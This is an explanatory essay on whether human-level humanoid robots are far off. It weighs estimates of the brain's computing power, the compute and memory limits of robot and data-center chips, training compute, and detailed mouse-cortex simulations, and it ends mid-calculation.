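# Are human-level humanoid robots far off? The arguments from computing power and from understanding the brain

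## What the argument claims

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a head, a trunk, two arms and usually two legs. A human-level humanoid robot could also do what an ordinary adult can do in thinking, dealing with other people and manual work. Honda's Asimo, the most famous humanoid of the 2000s, fell far short of this. It could greet people, follow them around and recognize about ten faces that someone had registered in advance.

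Many writers have held that such a robot is decades away, which would rule it out for the near term (here, within about ten years of 2026). They give two main reasons: computers are too weak, and scientists understand the brain too poorly. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A human-level humanoid robot must reproduce human cognition, including the ability to read faces and emotions and to notice when someone is lying.
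2. Reproducing human cognition takes more computing power than we have.
3. It also takes an understanding of the brain that we do not have.
4. So human-level humanoid robots are far off.

The conclusion also requires that the missing computing power or knowledge take a long time to arrive, an assumption writers tend to leave unstated. A shortage that ends in three years delays the robot by about three years. Given premise 1, either premise 2 or premise 3 is enough to imply that the robot can't be built yet, so a critic who shows that computers are already fast enough still has to address the brain science.

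This four-step version is a composite. Several writers supply pieces of it, and some of them would reject the pieces that the others supply.

### Where the premises come from

An early popular version is Big Think's *Will Humanoid Robots Ever Approach the Vastness of Human Intelligence?*, apparently by the physicist Michio Kaku. A June 4 post of the same title on his official website (Kaku, 2010) has the same opening sentences and links to Big Think for the rest. The date also fits the article's remark that NASA's Mars rovers, which landed in January 2004, had lasted just over six years.

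The article says that even a robot "perhaps as smart as your dog" may be decades away. It attributes this to the limits of computing power, since computers could not rewire themselves as the brain does when a stroke damages the area that moves an arm and neighboring areas take over, as they often do. Computers also lacked common sense. People know that strings can pull but not push, that mothers are older than their daughters and that the dead do not come back the next day. No line of mathematics contains these facts. Children learn them by interacting with the world, whereas programmers who tried to write them down needed millions of lines to begin to approach what a three-year-old knows. Language models have since given researchers another way to test this point. The article suggests that "maybe" tabletop quantum computers, which would calculate by the laws of quantum mechanics, could overcome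 these limits, but the best one at the time could only multiply 3 by 5.

The article clearly includes premise 2. At most, it implies premise 3, because it describes something brains do that engineers cannot copy but does not claim that neuroscience has to come first. It contains almost nothing about emotions and lies, apart from a proposal to fit robots with a shut-off chip in case they develop murderous thoughts once they are as clever as monkeys.

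The part about faces and lies comes up five years later, in the discussion of *Ex Machina* (2015), Alex Garland's film about a programmer, Caleb, who has to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava reads his micro-expressions, the slight, very brief facial movements that may reveal a feeling. She does it so well that Caleb calls her a "walking lie detector", a line Claire L. Evans quoted in Grantland's *Faces in the Crowd*. Ava's maker, Nathan, explains that emotional cues in faces were the biggest obstacle of the project, and that he overcame it by illegally collecting data from the world's smartphone cameras.

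David Freedman, a neurobiologist at the University of Chicago, comes closest to making the full argument in Sloan Science and Film's *Ex Machina*, where he was asked whether a real computer could do what Ava does. He said computer vision still had trouble with things that people find easy, such as recognizing a friend from behind or a face with something in front of it. Asked whether more data would help, he said the useful data would be about the brain. He said neuroscientists were a long way from an accurate circuit diagram of the brain or equations for its processing. They had learned a lot about tiny circuits but could not yet explain how great numbers of cells act together, a gap he compared to the lack of a reliable ten-day weather forecast.

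That is premise 3 and part of premise 1. But Freedman described brain science as the "most promising avenue" toward machines that see as people do, which leaves other avenues open. He also did not complain that computers were too weak. He said processors already ran through millions or billions of cycles a second, compared with about 100 in the brain, and he attributed the brain's advantage to processing everything in parallel. He saw no "secret sauce" in the brain that would make it impossible to duplicate.

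Other researchers gave different reasons for thinking human-level robots were far off. In ASU News' *How close are we to 'Westworld'?* (2016), the roboticist Heni Ben Amor called the television series' androids "very far away", partly because they have a good idea of a human partner's emotional state, which roboticists were not even working on. He stressed that a robot could do a single task better than any person but fail to apply what it knew to the next one. Marsden (2015), in *Alex Garland's film Ex Machina explores the limits of artificial intelligence*, quotes the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who said that researchers had no clue what a general theory of intelligence would look like and doubted that matching the brain's processing power would give them one. Shadbolt therefore accepts something close to premise 3 and treats premise 2 as irrelevant. Murray Shanahan, a professor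 of cognitive robotics who advised Garland, similarly said in Stuff's *Ex Machina* that human-level AI needed a few conceptual breakthroughs, which he could not see coming within 10 years but thought probable within 100.

Writers have disagreed about how well machines can read faces. Krotoski, in *The devil's in the data when it comes to human emotions*, does not expect a machine that could pass for a person in the street within half a century, and she connects this with how much evolution humans needed to read each other's faces. Slate's *Artificial Intelligence, Real Emotion?* (2015) claimed that computers already read expressions better than people do, so lying to robots would only get harder. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni, reviewing Ava's scenes in a video on Dailymotion, would not trust any system that judges lies from video alone. She found it hard to believe that a machine could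 catch a lie in a one-word answer, and thought that real mind reading would require direct access to the brain. If she is right, part of the difficulty is that faces reveal so little, which faster computers would not change.

### Comparing a brain with a computer

The human brain has tens of billions of neurons, the cells it uses for signaling. A neuron signals with a spike, a brief electrical pulse. It passes the signal on through synapses, connections where one neuron makes another more or less likely to spike. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn and how a damaged brain recovers.

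The usual measure of computing power is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs in one second. Neurons do not do arithmetic in this sense, so every FLOP/s figure for a brain depends on how many operations someone has decided to count for one spike arriving at one synapse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner*, suggested 10¹⁶ operations a second for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, or 10¹⁸, which is 100 times as many.

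A model needs computing power both for training and for running. Training uses data to set the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Running means using the finished model. A company can train a model once, over months, in a building full of processors, and then copy it into any number of robots. But each robot has to run the model fast enough to keep up with events around it, on a computer that it carries or can reach over a network. The claim that we lack the computing power might therefore mean that nobody can afford the training, or that no computer is small and fast enough to run the result. These problems could end at different times.

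The same distinction applies to the Big Think article's point about rewiring. A brain keeps changing its synapses as it uses them, while most AI models keep their parameters fixed after training. BBC Science Focus' *Robots will never think like us* draws the same contrast with living creatures, which do not learn once from a fixed pool of data. Continual learning may well require extra computing, but the difference is mainly one of method, because running a fixed model on a faster chip would not make it keep learning.

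### Simulation, emulation and task equivalence

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "reproduce" means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation matches a system's outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside the model, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

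Their example is a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a large amount of existing text) trained on one person's diary. The model can write convincing new entries in the diarist's style and with the diarist's opinions, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

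Task equivalence is a looser requirement. It means doing a task as well as a person does, by any method. If the task is to keep a clear and accurate record of the day, a program that does this as well as the diarist is task-equivalent for that job, even if it sounds nothing like the diarist and its method has no counterpart in a brain.

The strength of the other premises depends on which of these the robot needs. If it needs an emulated brain, premise 3 is very strong, since nobody can reproduce internal causes without knowing what they are. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know which biological details a faithful emulation must include. This also makes premise 2 hard to state precisely, because each added detail increases the computing power needed.

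A simulation depends more on records of human behavior than on neuroscience. Shanahan told Stuff that the internet holds an enormous number of such records in text, pictures and video, and that a sophisticated learning algorithm could learn a great deal from them. Nathan follows the same plan in the film when he takes data from phone cameras. This approach is weak at generalization, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data, and this is where the diary model fails.

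If task equivalence is enough, premise 3 is much weaker. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by evaluating 200 million positions a second. Evans noted in Grantland that it had no fusiform gyrus, the part of the brain that recognizes faces and, she says, a grandmaster's stock of positions. Its designers needed a very fast computer but no theory of how Kasparov thought. Premise 2 still applies if it refers to the computing that the best known method requires, which may be more than a brain does or much less. Shanahan told The Escapist that one can imagine human-level AI that is not human-like. In IoT For All's *Envisioning the Future*, Peter Scott, a former NASA computer scientist, applied this idea to Ava, arguing that her mind does not need every quirk of human psychology because she knows she is not human.

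A robot that does what an ordinary adult can do is, strictly, only task-equivalent to one. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to add that some abilities can, in practice, be achieved only by copying the brain. Reading people is the natural candidate. Deep Blue's designers had a definite goal because chess has complete rules and an undisputed winner. Nobody has written the rules for telling a pleased smile from a polite one, and often nobody finds out who guessed right. Whether the brain is therefore the only workable model is a factual question, and the answer could differ between abilities.

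### Three standards of "human-level"

Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* distinguishes the analytical intelligence that IQ tests measure from emotional and social intelligence. It compares robots with adults, since people who promise a robot as smart as a human don't mean a newborn. It also argues that human intelligence depends on having a body, so engineers would have to design a robot's body and mind together, which they do not know how to do.

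For humanoid robots this gives a thinking standard (reasoning, planning, language, common sense), a social standard (reading faces, emotions and lies) and a manual standard (using hands and moving about in ordinary places). A machine can do well on one and badly on another. Deep Blue, for example, played chess but needed a person to move its pieces. Language models are the main test of the thinking standard. Emotion-recognition software and lie detectors test the social standard, and robot hands and the humanoids now at work test the manual one. Estimates of the brain's computing power and models of animal brains bear directly on premises 2 and 3. The premises don't include consciousness, which takes up much of the writing on *Ex Machina*, because they concern what a robot can do.

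Manual skill is also missing from the argument, which is odd for an argument about robots. One explanation is that many writers thought the body was the easy part. An article in Scientific American said that arms and other mechanisms good enough for manual work already existed, but that the artificial brain was not yet good enough. Ratcliffe (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence with a Consciousness*, quotes Shanahan as expecting Ava's body in 10 or 15 years, but saying that her consciousness would require "a couple of conceptual breakthroughs". The film's other scientific adviser, the geneticist Adam Rutherford, saw more difficulty in building bodies. He told Stuff that a San Francisco company could get robots to walk, jump and drive cars, but could not get them to climb into a car.

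## How much computing power would match a human brain

To check premise 2, that computers are too weak, we need an estimate of the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith tried to find one in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He published a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), in the same week.

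Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. The computer would not have to emulate the brain, and the answer need not be the smallest number that would work. He compares the question to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is equivalent to. Carlsmith is wary of the popular idea that the brain has one "equivalent" in FLOP/s for much the same reason.

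The estimates vary so widely that they are easiest to compare as powers of ten. The number 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by 15 zeros, or a million billion, and adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do what the brain does. Modeling every molecule would take an enormous amount of computing, so a modeler must decide what to leave out. His rule is that a process inside a cell matters to behavior only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can ignore processes that don't affect those signals.

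The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks a neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so spikes arrive at synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second in total. In the simplest model, each arrival takes about one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per arrival, in case more is going on, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

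The estimate also has to include the computation that determines whether the receiving neuron spikes. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The top of that range is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through a neuron's membrane. He expects many computational neuroscientists to consider this model more detailed than necessary.

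Many earlier estimates assumed a higher spiking rate. Assuming 100 spikes a second instead of one makes the estimate 100 times as high.

This sum leaves out learning and signals that do not travel as ordinary spikes, such as some chemical messengers and local electric fields. Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty, but thinks the computation it requires may well fit within the same range, partly because some of its processes are slow and a model would not have to update them as often. He accepts that the other signals may matter to how people think, but doubts that they would add much to the computation needed, because each kind is slower, less precisely targeted, rarer or less clearly relevant to behavior than spikes are.

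### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is the functional method, which starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. This is usually the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10⁹ calculations a second would replace it, assuming its job is to detect edges and motion. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use or the number of neurons or synapses. Multiplying gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain.

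However, the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adapt to different lighting. More recently, researchers have used neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells fire. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, which depend heavily on the size of the image and on how the networks would grow to cover about a million output cells. The networks may also use many more operations than the job requires.

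Two reasonable ways of modeling the same organ give estimates for the brain that range from 10¹² to 10²⁰, a factor of a hundred million. It is hard to rely much on a method whose results vary so widely.

Carlsmith also bases an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into categories, uses about 10⁹ operations per picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, so the network would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed. Carlsmith guesses that matching people fully would take 100 times as much, and that the visual cortex devotes about 1% of its capacity to this kind of task, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up", and other plausible guesses give answers from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

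### A limit from physics

The limit method tries to put a ceiling on the answer. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least a certain amount of energy:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

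If every arithmetic operation erased one bit, a perfect computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore manage 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real arithmetic erases more than one bit per operation, so Carlsmith's figure falls to about 10²¹ if the computer works with eight-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ if it uses the kind of multiplying circuit found in current chips.

Landauer's principle limits erasing bits rather than computing itself, so this limit is not a strict ceiling. In theory, a computer can carry out calculations of any complexity while erasing very few bits, and nobody has shown that the brain's operations resemble a chip's arithmetic. Several experts Carlsmith spoke to were still confident that matching the brain takes far less computing power than the limit. He finds this persuasive mainly because of the energy brain tissue can be expected to spend on each step of a computation,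 an argument that hardly depends on Landauer's principle.

Carlsmith also mentions, but does not check, the approach of comparing how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts used it to get an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A looser estimate by the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
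|---|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁵ arrivals of spikes a second, 1–100 operations each | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, Moravec's estimate | 10⁹ calculations a second | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, neural networks | 10¹³–10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | Ten pictures a second at 10⁹ operations each | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Moving information | Speed of communication in brains and computers | 10¹⁴ or less; 10¹⁶–3 × 10¹⁷ |
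| Energy limit | 20 watts at body temperature | Ceiling of 10¹⁹–7 × 10²¹ |

### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Bostrom's range for the cortex, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, is above the first of these figures but well below the second.

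By this standard, large computers were already fast enough in 2020. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is above the range estimated by counting signals. A V100, a processor that cost about $10,000, reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith notes, however, that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question. He also warns that the way he found his experts may have favored people sympathetic to low estimates. And researchers cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs during an animal's normal activity, so nobody can check directly whether one operation per arriving spike is a reasonable estimate.

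Above all, Carlsmith did not ask how hard it would be to create the software. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts of human-level AI on the date when hardware would catch up with the brain, but they also recognized that software was a separate problem. Carlsmith says that even if his best guesses are right, AI systems as capable as the brain won't necessarily arrive soon.

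### Why the figure might be much higher

The most striking evidence for a higher figure comes from attempts to copy a single neuron. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial neural network to reproduce how a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron responds to its inputs. The network needed five to eight layers to match the model closely. Their paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2021 and is the first chapter of Beniaguev's *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). Carlsmith, who discusses an earlier version of the paper, says that a model of this kind could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, 10,000 times the upper limit of his own estimate.

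Simulating a neuron might take so much computing power because of its dendrites, the tree-like branches that receive most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce electrical spikes of their own, so the effect of one input may depend on which other inputs arrive nearby at about the same time. If this matters to thought, a single neuron works more like a small network, and a model that just adds up its inputs misses most of what it does.

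The figure also rises if the model has to update synapses more often. Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once every one to ten seconds. Updating each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second would instead take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, nearly all of them at synapses where no spike has just arrived.

Evolution also gives a more general reason to doubt that engineers could do the brain's work with less computing. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection has favored efficient ones for hundreds of millions of years. But evolution worked under constraints that engineers don't have. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on the food an animal could find, and be built from slow, unreliable cells, and evolution could never start the design again from scratch. The result may be very good for the energy it uses but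 still take many more operations than necessary.

Beniaguev's result has a similar weakness as evidence about the brain's requirements. It shows that one particular network is enough to copy a neuron, but not that a smaller one would fail or that the brain's abilities depend on every detail of what the neuron does. A model of the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator would need vastly more arithmetic than the calculator performs, so using the model to measure the calculator's power would greatly overstate it. Carlsmith makes the same point about computers, and adds that neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modeling each one may be excessive.

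Carlsmith finds the arguments for a figure below the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ more convincing than the arguments for one above it. He admits that his question somewhat favors this answer, since it is easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary. A figure like 10²¹ is a much more serious possibility for an emulation, which has to reproduce internal causes, than for a robot that only has to do the same tasks.

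### What a robot can carry

Many robot makers, including 1X and Boston Dynamics, are building on Jetson Thor, a computer that the chip company NVIDIA designed for robots. NVIDIA still used it in the humanoid it presented as a reference design in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Latest Robotics Breakthrough* (2026).

NVIDIA advertises 2,070 teraflops for Jetson Thor, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That would be twice Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, but the specifications in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) show that the figure assumes sparsity and four-bit numbers. Sparsity means that many of a model's parameters are zero, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them, and the figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Without sparsity, the figure is 1,035 teraflops. That still assumes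 four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. With eight-bit numbers, which can take 256, the computer reaches 517 teraflops without sparsity, and with sixteen-bit numbers about half of that.

Jetson Thor can perform between 0.25 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, depending on how many bits of precision are needed. Neural networks often work well with eight bits or even four, but nobody knows how many are needed to represent what matters about a synapse. The computer draws 40 to 130 watts, which is 2 to 6.5 times as much as a brain.

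Chips in data centers are much faster. One NVIDIA Rubin chip performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, or 4 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, an unofficial source, puts the chip's power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. That looks about right, because NVIDIA's own plan for a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 of these chips, so each one's share of the building's power is 2.5 kilowatts.

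The table uses those figures to show how much hardware each estimate of the brain's computing power would require. The calculations use eight-bit numbers and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin chip.

| If matching a brain takes | Jetson Thor computers | Rubin chips | Power for the Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 1.4 watts |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2 | 0.06 | 140 watts |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 190 | 6 | 14 kilowatts |
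| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 1.9 million | 57,000 | 140 megawatts |

The common claim that the brain is far more efficient than any computer depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it is about seven times as efficient as a Rubin chip. At 10¹³ FLOP/s it would be less efficient than the chip, and at 10²¹ it would be millions of times more efficient.

For premise 2, the table implies that a robot could nearly carry enough computing power if Carlsmith's best guess is right, but could not come close if the answer is 10¹⁷ or more. A small part of a data center could still supply 10¹⁷, and the industry as a whole could supply even 10²¹, though no one could sensibly dedicate that many chips to one robot. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that NVIDIA's Ian Buck said in late 2026 that the company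 was producing more than 1,000 racks of Rubin chips a month. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the 57,000 chips needed for 10²¹ are less than one month's production.

### Memory and batteries

The table counts only arithmetic, but a processor also has to fetch the numbers it works on. In robots, the tighter limit is often memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second.

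A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses that many of its parameters for each token. It multiplies each of them by a number and adds the result to a total, so each token takes about 98 billion operations. At 50 tokens a second, the model needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 1% of what Jetson Thor can do with eight-bit numbers, and it is below the lowest figure from counting signals in the brain.

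But the computer must also read all 49 billion parameters from memory for every token. At four bits each, they take up 24.5 gigabytes, so producing 50 tokens a second would require reading 1,225 gigabytes a second. Jetson Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 11 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic is. A Rubin chip can read 22,000 gigabytes a second, enough for about 900 tokens a second.

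Eleven tokens a second is faster than people talk, so it would be enough for simple conversation, but it is slow for a model that works through a problem in thousands of tokens before it answers. The model also has to fit into memory, and models of this kind usually have many more parameters than they use for any one token. If our example had ten times as many parameters as it uses per token, it would take up 245 gigabytes, nearly twice the 128 that Jetson Thor has.

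Measurements support this. Maheshwari reports that Jetson Thor produced 12.6 tokens a second with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, while handling up to eight requests at once. Generating those tokens takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 0.2% of the computer's four-bit capacity. Reading the prompts adds perhaps 16 times as much, which still leaves most of the capacity idle.

In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a smaller version, the T3000, with 865 teraflops instead of 2,070 but the same memory bandwidth. The company says it runs language models and robot models about as well as the larger one. If so, arithmetic speed was not limiting the larger one's performance on those models.

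One way around this is speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, so each reading of the parameters can produce more than one token. According to Maheshwari, this technique and four-bit numbers can further double Jetson Thor's speed.

A model of the brain itself would be far more demanding. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, or the memory of about 800 to 8,000 Jetson Thors. Carlsmith notes that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain model, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses and had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every step. The brain avoids much of this problem because it stores information where it computes, an advantage over present computers that a count of FLOP/s does not measure.

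Energy also limits how much computing power a robot can carry. Jetson Thor at full power would drain a one-kilowatt-hour battery in a little under eight hours, and a Rubin chip would drain it in about half an hour, even before the motors used anything. The robot would also have to get rid of the heat, and a Rubin chip gives off about as much as a large electric room heater. NVIDIA says a smaller module, the T3000, due in early 2027, uses roughly half as much power as the full-size module.

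### Leaving the thinking to a data center

A robot can do some of its computing remotely by sending camera images to a data center and receiving instructions, which removes most of the limits on power, weight and memory. This is also efficient, because the data center can read a model's parameters once and use them to compute instructions for many robots.

Using a remote data center adds delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,000 kilometers away takes at least 10 milliseconds, and real networks add more delay. Whether this matters depends on what the robot is doing. In Maheshwari's description of a humanoid's software, the layer that controls movement needs the shortest possible delay, for both safety and accuracy. Recognizing objects and planning a grasp can take slightly longer, and understanding a scene, planning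 a complex task or holding a conversation can take longer still.

For example, a controller that corrects the robot's balance 500 times a second has two milliseconds for each correction, so it can't wait for a computer 1,000 kilometers away. A robot deciding which dishes to wash first can wait half a second.

This suggests handling movement on board and slower thinking elsewhere. An unreliable connection is a harder problem than a slow one, since the robot still has to stay on its feet and avoid hurting anyone when the network fails. Manufacturers seem to want more computing on board for these reasons. *Nvidia unveils Thor-based modules for robots and edge AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports growing demand for compact hardware that can run advanced models on the device, with less delay and less reliance on remote computers.

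The models that fit on a robot's onboard computer are small. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Edge, designed to run on a Thor computer and let machines interpret what they see and generate actions, has 4 billion parameters. Good control of hands and legs may well need much larger models. If so, a shortage of onboard computing power would hold robots back even though data centers have plenty. That would be a narrower problem than the one in premise 2, and engineers could reduce it with better memory or more compact models.

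### Training compared with a human lifetime

The comparison so far has been about running a finished model, but training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ operations, a billion times as many.

People learn too, so one can compare a training run with the computing a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty.

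The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the thirty-year figure. Companies rarely publish these numbers, so there may well be larger runs.

This comparison also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Grok 4's training still used five times as many operations as a brain performs in thirty years. If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s, it performs 10³⁰ operations in thirty years, 2,000 times as many as the training run used. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would make up even a factor of 2,000 in less than five years, although the money and electricity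 required might well stop the growth first.

A count of operations does not distinguish between kinds of learning, so it does not show that Grok 4 had the equivalent of 500 human educations. The model was trained largely on text, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and had no practice handling objects. A child gets much less text but spends years handling things and watching what happens.

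The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations also leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over a very long time. If much of human ability comes from this inherited structure, then thirty years of brain activity is a poor guide to how much computation it would take to train a machine that starts with random connections.

This makes it hard to learn much from failure. Suppose a company uses 500 lifetimes' worth of computing to train a robot, and the robot still can't make a bed. Perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too low for the brain, and premise 2 is right after all. But the company may just as well have used the wrong data, or a training method that learns less from each example than a child does. Faster chips would help if the estimate is too low, but they would not by themselves produce recordings of hands at work. Carlsmith lists data among the resources that could still be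 out of reach when computers are fast enough to run the finished system.

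## Simulating a mouse cortex and a fruit fly's brain

Several research groups are trying to copy brains cell by cell, and their results show how much computing power and biological knowledge this takes. They usually call this "brain simulation", although they model the cells themselves and not just the animal's behavior. The most detailed large model, of a mouse's cortex, uses the full capacity of one of the world's fastest supercomputers. A model of a fruit fly's whole brain can run on a single graphics processor, so its remaining faults have little to do with computing power.

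### A mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

In November 2025, Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a model of an entire mouse cortex at SC25, a supercomputing conference. The model has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, and the team ran it on the Fugaku supercomputer. The biological data came from two Allen Institute databases, one on types of brain cell and the other on which regions send signals to which. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse's cortex, so the model follows a realistic overall plan but does not copy the connections of any particular mouse.

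Many large brain models treat a neuron as a single point. Kuriyama's team instead divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, which are short pieces of the cell joined together in the shape of a tree. Each compartment has its own voltage, and the basic rule for how it changes is:

capacitance × rate of change of voltage = current from neighboring compartments + current through ion channels + current from synapses

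Capacitance is the amount of charge it takes to change the voltage by one volt, and ion channels are pores in the cell's membrane that let charged atoms through. The computer calculates the voltage of every compartment, then repeats the calculation for a small fraction of a millisecond later. With 9 million neurons, it has to track billions of voltages.

Even this model simplifies the neuron. The website of Neulite, the program that ran it, lists the neuron model type as "perisomatic", meaning "around the cell body". In the Allen Institute's models of this type, only the area around the cell body has the channels that produce spikes, and the dendrites just pass currents along. The model therefore leaves out the spikes that real dendrites can produce.

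Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the project, told GeekWire that Fugaku took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of the cortex's activity. He called this impressive because even much smaller models with so much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The team's animation shows the cortex at rest, with neurons flashing as they spike. The model has no body and performs no task. Its synapses do not change with experience, so it cannot learn. Arkhipov said it also lacks a very detailed representation of sensory input to the cortex, and the effects of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond. He described the result as a demonstration of what computers can handle, and said that running a brain model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". His Japanese counterpart, Tadashi Yamazaki,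 likewise called it "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

### The same detail for a human brain

A rough calculation shows what it would take to run a human brain in this much detail. The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or about 4,000 to 40,000 times as many as the mouse model. If the cost grows in proportion, that many Fugakus could run a human brain at the same speed as the mouse cortex, 32 times slower than real time. A robot would have to think in real time, which takes 32 times as many:

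10¹⁴ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁰) × 32 ≈ 120,000 Fugakus

10¹⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁰) × 32 ≈ 1.2 million Fugakus

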